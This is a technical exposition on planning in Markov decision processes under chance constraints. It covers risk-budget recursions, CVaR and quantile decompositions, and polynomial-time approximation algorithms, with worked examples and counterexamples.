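From time t onward, no policy can earn more than the value given by the equation. Suppose a policy takes action a in state s and has an execution risk of at most b. Once the run reaches s′, the rest of the policy is itself a policy starting from s′, even if it uses the earlier history. Let β(s′) be its execution risk. Averaged over s′, these risks are at most b, so the equation allows them as budgets. By assumption, the rest of the policy earns at most W(t+1, s′, β(s′)).

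Some policy also achieves the value in the equation. The planner chooses the best action and budgets, then from each s′ follows a policy that earns W(t+1, s′, β(s′)) with risk at most β(s′). The execution risk from s is then at most the average of the budgets, which is at most b. For a randomized policy, the same argument applies to each outcome of the draw, and averaging over the outcomes completes the proof.

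The planner now compares only continuations that fit the same budget, so switching to a better one never breaks the constraint.

A budget is feasible if some policy can stay within it. The smallest feasible budget m(t, s) is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 in an allowed state at time T. In an allowed state before that,

m(t, s) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(t+1, s′).

A budget b is feasible exactly when b ≥ m(t, s). If drilling were the only action available at the rim, the smallest feasible budget there would be 0.1, and climbing would need a budget of at least 0.08. Extra budget stops helping once the budget covers the risk of the policy that would be chosen without any constraint, which is 0.08 for the rover.

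### What a little more risk is worth

If the planner may randomize, W is concave in the budget, meaning that each additional unit of risk is worth no more than the one before. This is because choosing between two policies by a coin toss averages both their rewards and their risks, as on the earlier graph of cost and failure probability. The graph of W is also made up of straight segments. For the rover, W rises from 4 to 4.4 with slope 5 and then stays flat.

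Without randomization, the graph is a staircase, with each step at the execution risk of some deterministic policy. Extra budget has no benefit until it reaches the next step, where a tiny increase can make a large difference, as when the rover's budget goes from 0.079 to 0.08.

For a randomizing planner, the slope is the failure penalty λ from the earlier sections. At λ = 5, climbing and drilling is worth 4.4 − 0.08 · 5 = 4, the same as surveying. On the rim, the slope is 20 up to a budget of 0.1, because drilling earns 2 more than photographs for a risk of 0.1. Since 20 exceeds 5, the planner gives the rim the full budget of 0.1.

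The same reasoning applies to every division of a budget. If extra risk raised the reward more in one next state than in another, the planner could do better by moving some budget to the first. So the reward gained per unit of extra risk stays the same from step to step, even as the budget changes. This is why solving the linear program with a failure flag could give an optimal randomized policy that doesn't depend on the remaining budget.

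Tracking the remaining risk budget can help a deterministic planner, since a single penalty on risk may not work for it. In the example where a left and a right path lead to the same state m, the equation gives one path a budget of 0.2 and the other a budget of 0, so the resulting policy takes the risk after only one of the paths.

### McMahan's reduced MDP

McMahan turns this idea into a new MDP, the "reduced MDP", whose states are pairs (s, b). An action consists of an original action and a budget β(s′) for each possible next state s′, and it is available only if the immediate cost plus the average of those budgets is at most b. When the process moves to s′, the new state is (s′, β(s′)). This turns a limit on the whole run into a limit on the actions available at each step. McMahan proves the reduction for deterministic policies and states that it extends to randomized ones.

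The construction also covers limits that must hold with certainty if the planner replaces the average of the next budgets with their maximum. Every next state can then receive the whole budget left after the immediate cost, so the planner does not have to divide it among them. This is why remembering the running cost was enough when δ = 0.

For a cost-limit constraint with δ above 0, McMahan first adds the running cost C to the state, so the full state is (s, C, b). C shows how close the run is to its limit, and b is the probability of exceeding the limit that the policy still allows. Charging 1 at the end of every run that exceeded the limit makes the expected charge equal to the probability of failure.

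McMahan's formula for the anytime version needs a correction. It adds 1 at every step where the running cost is above B, so its expected value is the expected number of such steps, not a probability. Adding 1 only at the first such step gives the probability that the running cost ever exceeds B. If costs can be negative, the state must also include a flag that records whether the 1 has already been added.

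A deterministic planner needs only finitely many budgets, one for each execution risk that a deterministic policy can have. For the rover, these budgets are 0 and 0.1 on the rim, and 0 and 0.08 at the start. But the number of budgets can grow very fast. With two states, two actions and ten steps, McMahan's bound on this number is 2^1023, which is also the number of deterministic history-dependent policies in the first section.

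### One update is a knapsack problem

Even with a short list of budgets, a single update of the equation can be hard. For a fixed action a, giving next state s′ the budget β contributes p(s′ | s, a) · W(t+1, s′, β) to the value and uses p(s′ | s, a) · β of the present budget. If each next state can receive either nothing or one particular amount, choosing which states receive theirs is a knapsack problem with capacity b. The three-state example with a deterministic policy was one such update.

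McMahan's algorithm assigns budgets to the next states one at a time, keeping a table of the best value for each amount assigned so far, much like the knapsack table in the first section. With 20 next states and ten possible budgets for each, there are 10^20 combinations, but the table needs only one column for each distinct amount. The number of distinct amounts can also be exponential, so the polynomial-time version rounds them.

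If the planner may randomize, the value curves are concave and the update is only a fractional knapsack problem. But the curves can have many linear pieces, and the linear program with a failure flag avoids computing them.

### The budget as a martingale

When the policy allocates its whole budget b, the expected next budget equals b. In the first example, a budget of 0.1 became 1 with probability 0.04 and 0.0625 with probability 0.96. If the policy does this at every step, the budget is a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

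Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, use this property to control systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Their starting point is a lemma from earlier work. A way of controlling the system has a failure probability of at most η if and only if there is a martingale q that

1. starts at η,
2. always stays between 0 and 1, and
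3. equals 1 at the end of every run that fails.

For one direction, the failure probability is at most the expected final value of q, which equals its starting value η. For the other direction, let q be the probability of failure given everything observed so far, plus any part of η the controls leave unused. If q reaches 1, it stays there.

The planner then controls both the system and how strongly q responds to each disturbance. Because the disturbances act continuously, q never jumps. On a run that ends in failure, q climbs gradually to 1 as the system approaches the forbidden region. At q = 1, the best controls are those of the unconstrained problem, as with a budget of 1 above.

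Huynh and colleagues developed this approach partly in response to methods that fix the required safety for each moment in advance. They argue that a vehicle should demand more safety among obstacles and less in open space. However, the budget often has to be larger among obstacles and smaller in open space, because it can never be below the smallest achievable risk, which is higher among obstacles, and because there may be little to gain from taking a risk in open space. They are still right that the allowed risk should depend on what has happened during the run.

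Their algorithm samples points from the combined space of positions and budgets and builds a series of increasingly detailed finite MDPs. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the resulting policy satisfies the constraint approaches 1, and its cost approaches the optimum. Unlike the Lagrangian method, the algorithm can produce a usable policy without first finding λ, which matters for a robot that has to act while it is still computing.

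### Budgets for a learner without a model

All these calculations use the transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the budget to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. The algorithm, ProSh, has no model of the system. Its budget limits the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run. As in Gan and Mandal's work, execution risk is a special case of this cost if we ignore discounting, as the next few paragraphs do.

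A learner that doesn't know the possible next states can't assign a budget to each of them. ProSh therefore assigns one budget y to each action. It also learns an estimate of the smallest achievable expected cost, written Q(s, a) after action a and m(s′) from state s′. When the run reaches s′, the new budget is

m(s′) + y − Q(s, a).

Each next state thus receives the minimum it needs plus the same surplus.

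Before each action, a component called a shield checks whether the budget that the proposed actions need on average fits within the current budget. If it doesn't, the shield randomly substitutes the safest known action just often enough to meet the current budget. Suppose the rover has a budget of 0.05 and proposes to climb and then drill, which needs 0.08. The shield substitutes the safest action with probability (0.08 − 0.05)/0.08 = 0.375. If that action is to survey, this gives the optimal policy found above.

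Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a small example to show why the budget should limit the average cost. The expected cost may be at most 0.5. One action leads to a cost above this limit and the other to a cost below it, and the optimal policy chooses each half the time. A method that applied the limit to every run separately would never allow the first action. If the two costs are 1 and 0, ProSh can give the actions budgets of 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

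Giving the same surplus to every next state can lose much of the reward it could earn. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In each, a risky action fails with probability 0.2, but it earns 10 in the first state and 1 in the second. With a budget of 0.1, it is best to give 0.2 to the first state and nothing to the second, for an expected reward of 5. If both receive 0.1, the policy takes the risky action half the time in each state, and the expected reward falls to 2.75. For this reason, the optimality proof for ProSh covers only deterministic environments, where an action has a single next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning another function that estimates where risk is worth taking.

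The safety guarantee depends on how accurately ProSh estimates the smallest achievable cost. If the estimate is off by at most Δ and the discount factor is γ, the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess could be as large as 2 under this bound. That may be acceptable for a cost limit of 10, which several of the experiments used, but the bound is uninformative for a failure probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

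In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept the average cost below or close to the limit, while most competing methods exceeded it. One competitor, PPO-Saute, was also safe. It tracks how much of the cost limit a run has left, so its memory is a record of the past. It earned very little reward in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal, but it earned the most of any method in a task with a hopping robot. The experiments measured average costs, so they don't show how often individual runs exceeded the limit.

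### Budgets that only record the past

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, also use "budget" for a running total that counts down. They study a planner who knows the transition probabilities only approximately. The planner maximizes the expected reward under the worst possible model for reward, while keeping the expected utility, a second kind of reward, above a required level under the worst possible model for utility. The budget is the required utility minus the utility collected so far.

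Even the best Markov policy can be suboptimal in a chance-constrained MDP, unlike in an ordinary expectation-constrained MDP. In one example, the first move leads to one of two states, one giving a reward of 1 and the other a utility of 1. Both lead to a last state, where the planner chooses between another reward of 1 and another utility of 1. The required utility is 1.

A policy that remembers whether the first move yielded reward or utility can choose the other at the end, so every run has a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. If the probability of each first state is known only to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, a Markov policy must choose utility at the end with probability at least 0.55, because the first move may yield utility only 45% of the time. Its worst-case expected reward is then at most 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. If both probabilities were exactly 0.5, it could choose reward and utility half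 the time each and still average 1 of both.

To find the policy, Ganguly and Ghosh impose the constraint again at every pair of state and budget where some policy can meet it. In general this is stricter than the original constraint. Suppose the first step gives a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the required expected utility is 0.5. The first step provides that on average, so the policy can always choose a reward of 1 at the second step. Under the stricter rule, a run that received 0 must instead choose a utility of 0.5, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.5. A running total belongs to a single path, so high utility on one path can't make up for low utility on another. A budget that the policy allocates among possible outcomes does allow this.

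### Risk levels and conditional value-at-risk

A similar recursion fails for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), another common measure of risk. CVaR at level α is the average total reward in the worst fraction α of runs. Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to maximize it by adding the risk level to the state. The levels of the next states average to the current level, as risk budgets do. Many later papers used this method, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can return the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides the range of levels.

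In their counterexample, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State s₂ always gives a reward of 10. In s₁, action a₁ gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, while a₂ always gives 0.

| Action in s₁ | Worst half of the runs | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | two fifths end at −50 and three fifths at 10 | −14 |
| a₂ | all end at 0 | 0 |

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

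For a fixed action in s₁, the CVaR is the smallest average over all permitted divisions of the worst half between s₁ and s₂. The minimizing division shows where the worst runs are, and it is calculated only after the planner has fixed the policy. The recursion reverses this order by choosing the best action in s₁ separately for each division. No real policy can do this, because it has to fix its action in s₁ beforehand. The smallest value the recursion finds is 4, with level 0.6 at s₁. The two actions tie at that level, so a planner who follows the recursion could choose a₁, whose true CVaR is −14.

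In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show that when a policy bases its actions on the risk level, the recursion never underestimates the policy's true CVaR and can overestimate it. The recursion is exact for a fixed policy that ignores the level, and Hau and colleagues also prove this. Godbout and Durand also construct a process in which no single policy based on states and levels is optimal for every starting level. They advise training a separate policy for each level of interest.

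There is a sound alternative that tracks the running total. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the formula

CVaR at level α = max over c of ( c − E[max(c − total, 0)]/α ).

For a fixed number c, the planner only has to maximize an expectation, which Bellman's recursion can do if the state includes c minus the rewards so far. The planner then searches for the best c. This works because both steps are maximizations, and their order doesn't matter. The recursion on risk levels, by contrast, exchanges a maximum with a minimum, which can change the result.

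### Why quantiles are different

A chance constraint corresponds to a quantile, or value-at-risk. A policy satisfies P(total < V) ≤ δ exactly when V is at most the upper δ-quantile of the total, which is the largest target that the policy misses with probability at most δ. Hau and colleagues prove that a recursion on risk levels is correct for this quantile.

Their proof uses the same argument as the induction above. The total misses a target with probability at most α exactly when the planner can assign each next state i a level ζ_i such that

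P(miss the target from i) ≤ ζ_i for every i, and Σ p_i · ζ_i ≤ α.

The planner chooses both the levels and the actions by maximizing, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. In the counterexample for CVaR, suppose the planner wants the highest target it can miss with probability at most 0.3. Giving s₁ a level of 0.6 and s₂ a level of 0 allows action a₁, which yields a total of at least 10 on all but the 20% of runs that end at −50. The recursion returns the correct answer of 10.

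The choice between the upper and lower quantile matters when the total has only a few possible values. If a fair coin flip decides whether the total is 0 or 1, the upper quantile at level 0.5 is 1, while the lower quantile, which Xia and Pan used, is 0. Hau and colleagues show that a recursion for the lower quantile must keep the average level strictly below α. Other researchers had overlooked this difference in an earlier algorithm.

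A planner who only wants to reach the highest possible target can track the risk budget instead of the running total. In Xu and Mannor's example, action a at s₁ gives a certain 0, while action b gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. The best target from s₁ is 0, using action a, if the budget is below 0.5, and 1, using action b, if the budget is at least 0.5.

Suppose the starting budget is 0.25. The policy gives a budget of 0 to the half of the runs that earn +1 at the first step and 0.5 to the half that earn −1. The first group takes a and ends at 1, and the second takes b and reaches 0 half the time. The total is therefore at least 0 with probability 0.75, as it was when the policy remembered the total. If the planner instead maximizes a separate reward under a cost limit, the budget alone is not enough, because the best action also depends on how much cost the run can still incur.

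## What can be approximated in polynomial time

An approximation algorithm for a chance-constrained MDP can give up some reward, allow a failure probability slightly above δ, or let the total cost slightly exceed the limit B. The kind of failure and the class of policies determine which of these makes a polynomial-time algorithm possible.

Under a failure-state constraint, backward induction finds the safest policy, which is admissible if any policy is. An algorithm can then respect δ exactly and lose only some reward. Under a cost limit, even finding an admissible policy is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimal reward must therefore relax B or δ.

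The table shows which small concessions are enough when there is one constraint and costs are not too large.

| Failure | Policies | Sufficient concession |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden state | Randomized | None |
| Entering a forbidden state | Deterministic | Either reward or failure probability |
| Exceeding a cost limit | Randomized | Cost limit |
| Exceeding a cost limit | Deterministic | Cost limit, and either reward or failure probability |

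### The least risk for each level of reward

Khonji's algorithm searches for deterministic Markov policies under a failure-state constraint, with nonnegative rewards. For each state, time and reward amount, it stores the smallest execution risk with which a policy can earn at least that amount. It rounds rewards down to a grid to keep the number of amounts small, but it doesn't round risks.

Suppose the first step of a run earns nothing and leads to the states Left and Right with equal probability. In Left, a safe action earns 2, while a risky action earns 6 and fails with probability 0.1. In Right, a safe action earns 1, while a risky action earns 9 and fails with probability 0.3. With a grid step of 2, the rewards in Right become 0 and 8. The least risks are then:

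| Reward of at least | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | impossible |
| Right | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

To fill in an entry for the start, the algorithm tries every way of requiring one amount from Left and another from Right. For an entry of 5, the two amounts must average at least 5. Requiring 6 from Left and 4 from Right has a risk of 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.2. Requiring 2 from Left and 8 from Right has a risk of only 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15, so the algorithm stores 0.15 together with these two amounts. With a grid step of 1, the entries for the start are:

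| Reward of at least | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least risk at the start | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

If δ = 0.15, the largest admissible entry is 5. The stored amounts then lead to the safe action in Left and the risky one in Right. The true expected reward is 5.5, which is higher than the table entry because the algorithm always rounds down.

### How the rounding errors add up

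Let h be the horizon and U_max the largest reward for a single action. At time k, Khonji uses the grid step

L_k = ε · U_max / ((h − k)(ln h + 1)).

Rounding loses at most one grid step at each time, so the total loss is at most

L₀ + … + L_{h−1} = ε · U_max · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h) / (ln h + 1) ≤ ε · U_max.

The inequality holds because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h is at most ln h + 1. Khonji's grid is finest at the start, when the possible totals are largest. An equal step of ε · U_max / h at every time would be simpler and have the same error bound. With h = 10 and ε = 0.1, the equal step needs about 1,000 amounts at the start, compared with about 3,300 for Khonji's grid.

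If every action has at most γ possible next states, the running time is of order

((h² ln h + 1)/ε)^(γ+1) · |A| · |S|.

For ten steps, 100 states, five actions, two possible next states and ε = 0.1, this is about 6 · 10^12. Each additional possible next state multiplies that number by about 2,300, because the algorithm tries every combination of amounts.

Khonji avoids this growth by treating the update as a knapsack problem in which the planner must choose exactly one amount for each next state, minimizing the total risk while reaching the required reward. After rounding again, Khonji solves this quickly with a table like the one for the ordinary knapsack. The total error is then at most three times the sum above, so Khonji makes the grid steps three times smaller.

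These bounds limit the loss to ε · U_max, whereas an FPTAS must limit it to ε times the optimum. To get the FPTAS guarantee, Khonji assumes that the optimum is at least U_max. He argues that no admissible policy can include an action whose reward exceeds the optimum, so the planner can delete such actions. But an admissible policy may take such an action in a state it rarely reaches.

Suppose the run reaches a certain state with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends with reward 0. In that state, a risky action earns 100 and fails with probability 0.1, while a safe action earns 0. With δ = 0.1, the best policy takes the risky action, for an expected reward of 1 and a total risk of 0.001. But with ε = 0.1 and two steps, the grid step at the start is 2.95. Every policy's reward there rounds down to 0, so the algorithm picks the policy with the least risk and earns 0.

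The planner can avoid this problem by multiplying each reward by the probability of reaching it, and then rounding the result. This works when only one path leads to each state, because the path's probability is then known in advance.

### Short horizons and local transitions

*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) weights rewards this way. Its planner may see only noisy signals of the state, so a plan must specify an action for each history of actions and observations. These histories form a tree. A plan can include an action only if it includes the actions leading to it, and it can choose at most one action after each observation.

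The algorithm rounds rewards down to multiples of εP/n, where n is the number of action sequences in the tree and P is the largest weighted reward. The n rounding errors add up to at most εP. The optimum is at least P once the planner has removed actions that no admissible plan can include. The running time is of order n³/ε.

The running time is polynomial only if the horizon is constant, staying fixed as the numbers of states, actions and observations grow. With five actions, ten observations and three steps, there are 12,755 action sequences. A fourth step raises this to 637,755 and multiplies the running time by about 125,000. According to the paper, many applications have short horizons, such as a self-driving vehicle that plans less than ten seconds ahead. Earlier research had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum over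 long horizons when the state is only partly observable.

The 2023 paper allows long horizons but requires transitions to be disjoint, meaning that no two states at the same time can lead to a common later state. The possible runs then form a tree, in which each state has only one predecessor. Without this restriction, two predecessors might require different amounts from the same state and so call for different actions there, but a Markov policy can choose only one.

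Khonji then relaxes this to local transitions, where a state may share possible futures with at most a fixed number of other states at the same time step, however large the problem is. This condition is hard to meet for a rover on a grid, because two squares share a future whenever the rover could reach a common square from both in the time left. With a longer horizon, each square shares futures with more of the others.

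When transitions are local, the algorithm groups states that share futures and considers combinations of required amounts, one for each state in the group. When several policies meet the same requirements, it keeps the one with the smallest sum of risks over the group. This can discard the optimal policy, because the run may be much more likely to reach some states in the group than others.

For example, suppose a run reaches state A with probability 0.1 and state B with probability 0.9. From A, it moves to x or y with equal probability, and from B to x or z with equal probability. At x, y and z, the policy chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns 1. The risky action fails with probability 0.2 at x, 0.02 at y and 0.34 at z.

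| Where the policy takes the risk | Reward from A and B | Risk from A and B | Sum of the two risks | Risk of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at x | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| At y and z | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.154 |

With δ = 0.1, taking the risk only at x is optimal and earns 0.5. The algorithm discards this policy in favour of taking the risk at y and z, which is inadmissible. The best admissible policy it keeps takes the risk only at y and earns 0.05. Khonji only briefly sketches the proof for local transitions, and this example shows that the algorithm as written doesn't have the claimed guarantee. The idea is sound for disjoint transitions if the planner weights the rewards.

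### Why rewards must not be negative

If rewards can be negative, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. An algorithm that guarantees even a thousandth of the optimum must return a policy with positive value whenever one exists. Subtracting a constant from every policy's value can make finding one as hard as solving the original problem exactly.

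In the earlier two-step knapsack, three equally likely states offer risky rewards of 6, 10 and 12. The best deterministic policy earned 22/3, and the next best admissible one earned 6. Giving the first step a reward of −7 lowers these values to 1/3 and −1. The optimum is then the only admissible policy with a positive value, so an algorithm with any positive approximation ratio has to find it. In general, subtracting the right amount turns the question of whether an admissible policy can earn at least V into the question of whether one can earn more than 0. The first question is NP-hard, so the second is too. The same argument applies when the planner minimizes a cost that can be positive or negative.

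Khonji also excludes negative costs in the constraint. This is unnecessary if every run has h steps and there is one limit on the expected total cost. The planner can then make every cost nonnegative by adding a constant to each and h times that constant to the limit, which leaves the problem unchanged.

An algorithm that guarantees a value within a fixed amount of the optimum avoids the difficulty with negative rewards, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the difference between two policies' values.

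### Demanding a value from each next state

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, also minimizes the cost of reaching a given reward, but lets the policy remember the reward it still has to earn. The augmented state is (s, v), where v is the value demanded from the present point on. The policy chooses an action a and a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state, subject to

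r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≥ v.

If the run moves to s′, the next augmented state is (s′, v(s′)). The planner computes the least cost for every demand and starts the run with the largest demand whose cost is within the limit. The demand works like the remaining risk budget, with reward and risk exchanged.

Remembering the demand removes the need for local transitions. In the earlier example where a left and a right path meet at m, the policy can set the demand at m to a reward of 1 after the left path and 0 after the right path, so it takes the risk only after the left path. Khonji's policies must choose the same action at m after either path.

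As with budgets, McMahan chooses the demands for the next states one at a time. Number the next states 1, 2, …, n, and let u be the immediate reward plus the probability-weighted demands chosen so far. For an expected cost, the least cost of the remaining choices is

g(i, u) = min over v_i of [ p_i · C(i, v_i) + g(i+1, u + p_i · v_i) ],

where C(i, v_i) is the least cost of meeting demand v_i from next state i. After the last next state, g is 0 if u is at least the required value v and infinite otherwise.

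In the example with Left and Right, suppose the demand at the start is 5. Demanding 2 from Left gives u = 1, so Right must contribute the remaining 4, which requires a demand of 8. Demanding 6 from Left gives u = 3 and leaves a demand of 4 for Right. The recursion compares the costs of these choices and gives the same answer as Khonji's table.

The number of possible values of u can still be exponential, so McMahan rounds both the demands and the partial sums. Errors from rounding the demands add up over time, while errors from rounding the partial sums add up over the next states within each step. Rounding values can lower the reward, but the policy still satisfies the cost limit because the planner doesn't round the costs.

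The method covers any cost that the planner can compute by working backwards in time and, at each step, processing the possible next states one at a time. For an expected cost, the planner adds up the next states' costs, weighted by probability. For a limit on the total cost that must hold with certainty, it takes the maximum of the next states' costs, and a similar rule covers limits that must hold with certainty at every step. McMahan gives an FPTAS for deterministic policies under each of these three constraints. The FPTAS for expected costs answered a question that had been open for almost 25 years, since Feinberg's hardness proof.

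McMahan's statement that the method cannot handle chance constraints refers to cost limits. The method covers failure-state constraints, because adding a failure flag to the state turns such a constraint into a limit on an expected cost. A planner can therefore approximate the best deterministic policy with memory under such a constraint, without restricting the horizon or the way paths meet.

### Rounding the budget up

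In the 2025 paper, McMahan relaxes the constraint instead of the reward. The augmented state contains a budget, as in the reduced MDP of the previous section, and the algorithm rounds this budget up to a multiple of a small step ℓ. Any policy that fits the original budget also fits the rounded one, so rounding loses no reward, but the chosen policy may slightly violate the original constraint.

Suppose δ = 0.14 in the example with Left and Right. The best deterministic policy takes the risk only in Left and earns 3.5. With ℓ = 0.05, the budget rounds up to 0.15, which allows a policy that takes the risk in Right instead. That policy earns 5.5 but fails with probability 0.15, which exceeds δ by 0.01.

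The general algorithm assigns budgets to the next states one at a time and rounds the partial total up after each. With S states, there can be S next states, so these roundings add up to at most Sℓ. Rounding the assigned budgets themselves adds at most ℓ more. To avoid rejecting any choice that was originally admissible, the algorithm therefore accepts totals up to (S + 1)ℓ above the present budget. Over H steps, with one more rounding at the start, the excess is at most

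ℓ · (1 + (S + 1)H).

Setting this equal to ε gives the required step size ℓ. With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.01, ℓ is about 0.000005, so there are about 202,000 possible budgets between 0 and 1.

The algorithm is a (0, ε)-additive bicriteria approximation, meaning that it loses no reward and exceeds the constraint's limit by at most ε. If no policy satisfies the original constraint, the algorithm either reports this or returns a policy that satisfies the relaxed constraint. The proofs in the main text are for deterministic policies. An appendix briefly explains how to extend them to randomized policies by replacing each maximization with a linear program.

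The guarantee of no lost reward applies when the model has finitely many states. For continuous states, the algorithm must first divide the states into cells, and both the reward and the constraint may be off by ε. McMahan's corollary for this case covers expected costs and limits that must hold with certainty, but not chance constraints. A tiny difference in cost can decide whether a run exceeds the limit, so the failure indicator doesn't satisfy the proof's smoothness condition on costs.

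### Which part of a cost-limit constraint has slack

For a failure-state constraint, only the probability has slack, so the policy fails with probability at most δ + ε. For a cost limit, the guarantee is

P(total cost > B + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

The state has to include the running cost, which can have too many possible values, so the planner rounds it. This rounding creates the slack in the cost limit B, and rounding the budgets creates the slack in the failure probability δ. The two tolerances have different units, so it makes sense to choose them separately. For example, a driver with 60 minutes to reach the airport and δ = 0.05 might accept arriving within 61 minutes with a failure probability of at most 0.06.

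To find an optimal deterministic policy without losing reward, a polynomial-time algorithm needs slack in both the cost limit and the failure probability δ. In the knapsack problem with fixed costs, a deterministic policy exceeds the limit with probability 0 or 1, so allowing a slightly higher failure probability changes nothing. An algorithm with slack only in δ would therefore solve the knapsack problem exactly.

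In the two-step knapsack with a forbidden set, by contrast, slack in the cost limit B does not help. If failure has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, a run's total is either 0 or 1, so raising B from 0 to 0.01 allows no additional runs. An algorithm with slack only in B would again have to solve a knapsack problem exactly.

A planner who must keep the failure probability at or below δ can give up some reward instead. The planner rounds the costs down and adds the rounded running cost to the state. The failure probability can then be treated as an expected cost, so McMahan's 2024 method applies. The resulting deterministic policy earns nearly the optimal reward, and its total cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ.

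For randomized policies, only the cost limit needs to be relaxed. The planner can round all costs down to multiples of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, and solve Xu and Mannor's linear program on pairs of state and running cost. Rounding never raises the total cost, so every admissible policy remains admissible and the planner loses no reward. It lowers the total by less than ε, so the true total exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ.

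McMahan claims to have found the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints, and describes Xu and Mannor's algorithm as pseudo-polynomial. But McMahan's 2025 algorithm requires costs to be bounded by a polynomial in the input length, and under this condition, rounding makes Xu and Mannor's method polynomial too. Xu and Mannor had already mentioned rounding for the constrained problem, so McMahan's claim to be first is more convincing for deterministic policies than for randomized ones.

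### Running time

With m constraints, H steps, S states, A actions and costs that vary over a range of width c, the running time of the 2025 algorithm is of order

H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2) · A · c^(3m) / ε^(3m).

The algorithm has to keep a separate budget for each constraint, so each added constraint multiplies the number of combinations. For one expected-cost constraint with 20 steps, 100 states, five actions, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 6.4 · 10^27. A second constraint multiplies this by 6.4 · 10^21.

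For a cost-limit chance constraint, S in the formula must be replaced by the number of pairs of state and rounded running cost. McMahan puts this number on the order of S · H² · c/ε, which is about four million here, so the formula gives about 2.6 · 10^55 steps. These are worst-case bounds that omit constant factors, but no computer could carry out anything near that many steps. For the same problem, the linear program for randomized policies has about 400 million unknowns. That is still very large, but the difference shows how much of the computation comes from requiring a deterministic policy.

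The advantage of the 2025 method is that one algorithm can handle different kinds of constraints together. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its expected CO₂ emissions within a limit, and may exceed a limit on wear only with a small probability.

### Limits on any improvement

One unavoidable condition of the 2025 result is that the costs must not be too large relative to ε. Suppose the weights and the capacity B in a knapsack problem are whole numbers, and a solution may exceed the capacity by at most 0.5. Any set that weighs at most B + 0.5 then weighs at most B, so the slack has no effect. An algorithm that ran in polynomial time for weights of any size would therefore solve the knapsack problem exactly. Dividing the weights by a large number doesn't help, because ε then has to shrink by the same factor, and the running time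 grows with 1/ε.

A relative tolerance avoids this condition when costs cannot be negative. The planner can divide every cost by B, which makes the limit 1, and then reduce any single cost above 2 to 2, since the run exceeds the limit either way. All costs then lie between 0 and 2, and a slack of 0.01 is 1% of the original limit. In this form, the algorithm works even for a knapsack whose weights have thirty digits, if the set it returns is allowed to be 1% too heavy.

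The number of constraints must also stay fixed as the problem grows. McMahan shows this by reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem without the requirement to return to the start. States and actions again represent the points and connections of a network, and each point has a constraint requiring the run to visit it. A run that visits all n points in n − 1 steps must visit each exactly once, so an admissible policy must follow a Hamiltonian path.

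Allowing small constraint violations doesn't make this easier. If a visit to a point counts as 1 and the constraint requires a count of at least 1 with certainty, lowering the required count to 0.99 still forces the run to visit the point. Finding even an approximately admissible policy is therefore NP-hard. McMahan states that this remains true when the number of constraints grows only as a small fixed power of the input length. With expected costs and randomized policies, however, linear programming can handle many constraints in polynomial time.

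### Experiments and unknown probabilities

There is little experimental evidence for any of these schemes. Khonji's 2019 and 2023 papers report no experiments. The 2025 paper describes one test, on a knapsack whose capacity the policy must never exceed, so the test doesn't involve a failure probability.

The test compared McMahan's algorithm with a standard FPTAS for the knapsack and with a variant that learns a function for assigning budgets instead of computing a full table. The learned variant was the fastest and the FPTAS the slowest. All three achieved high values. The FPTAS always respected the capacity, McMahan's algorithm almost always did, and the learned variant exceeded it the most. The paper gives no figures for these results.

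All of these schemes also assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, published in September 2026, studies the case where a program must learn them. Its policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on additional parameters of the run. If these parameters can take only one value, the policy depends on the state alone.
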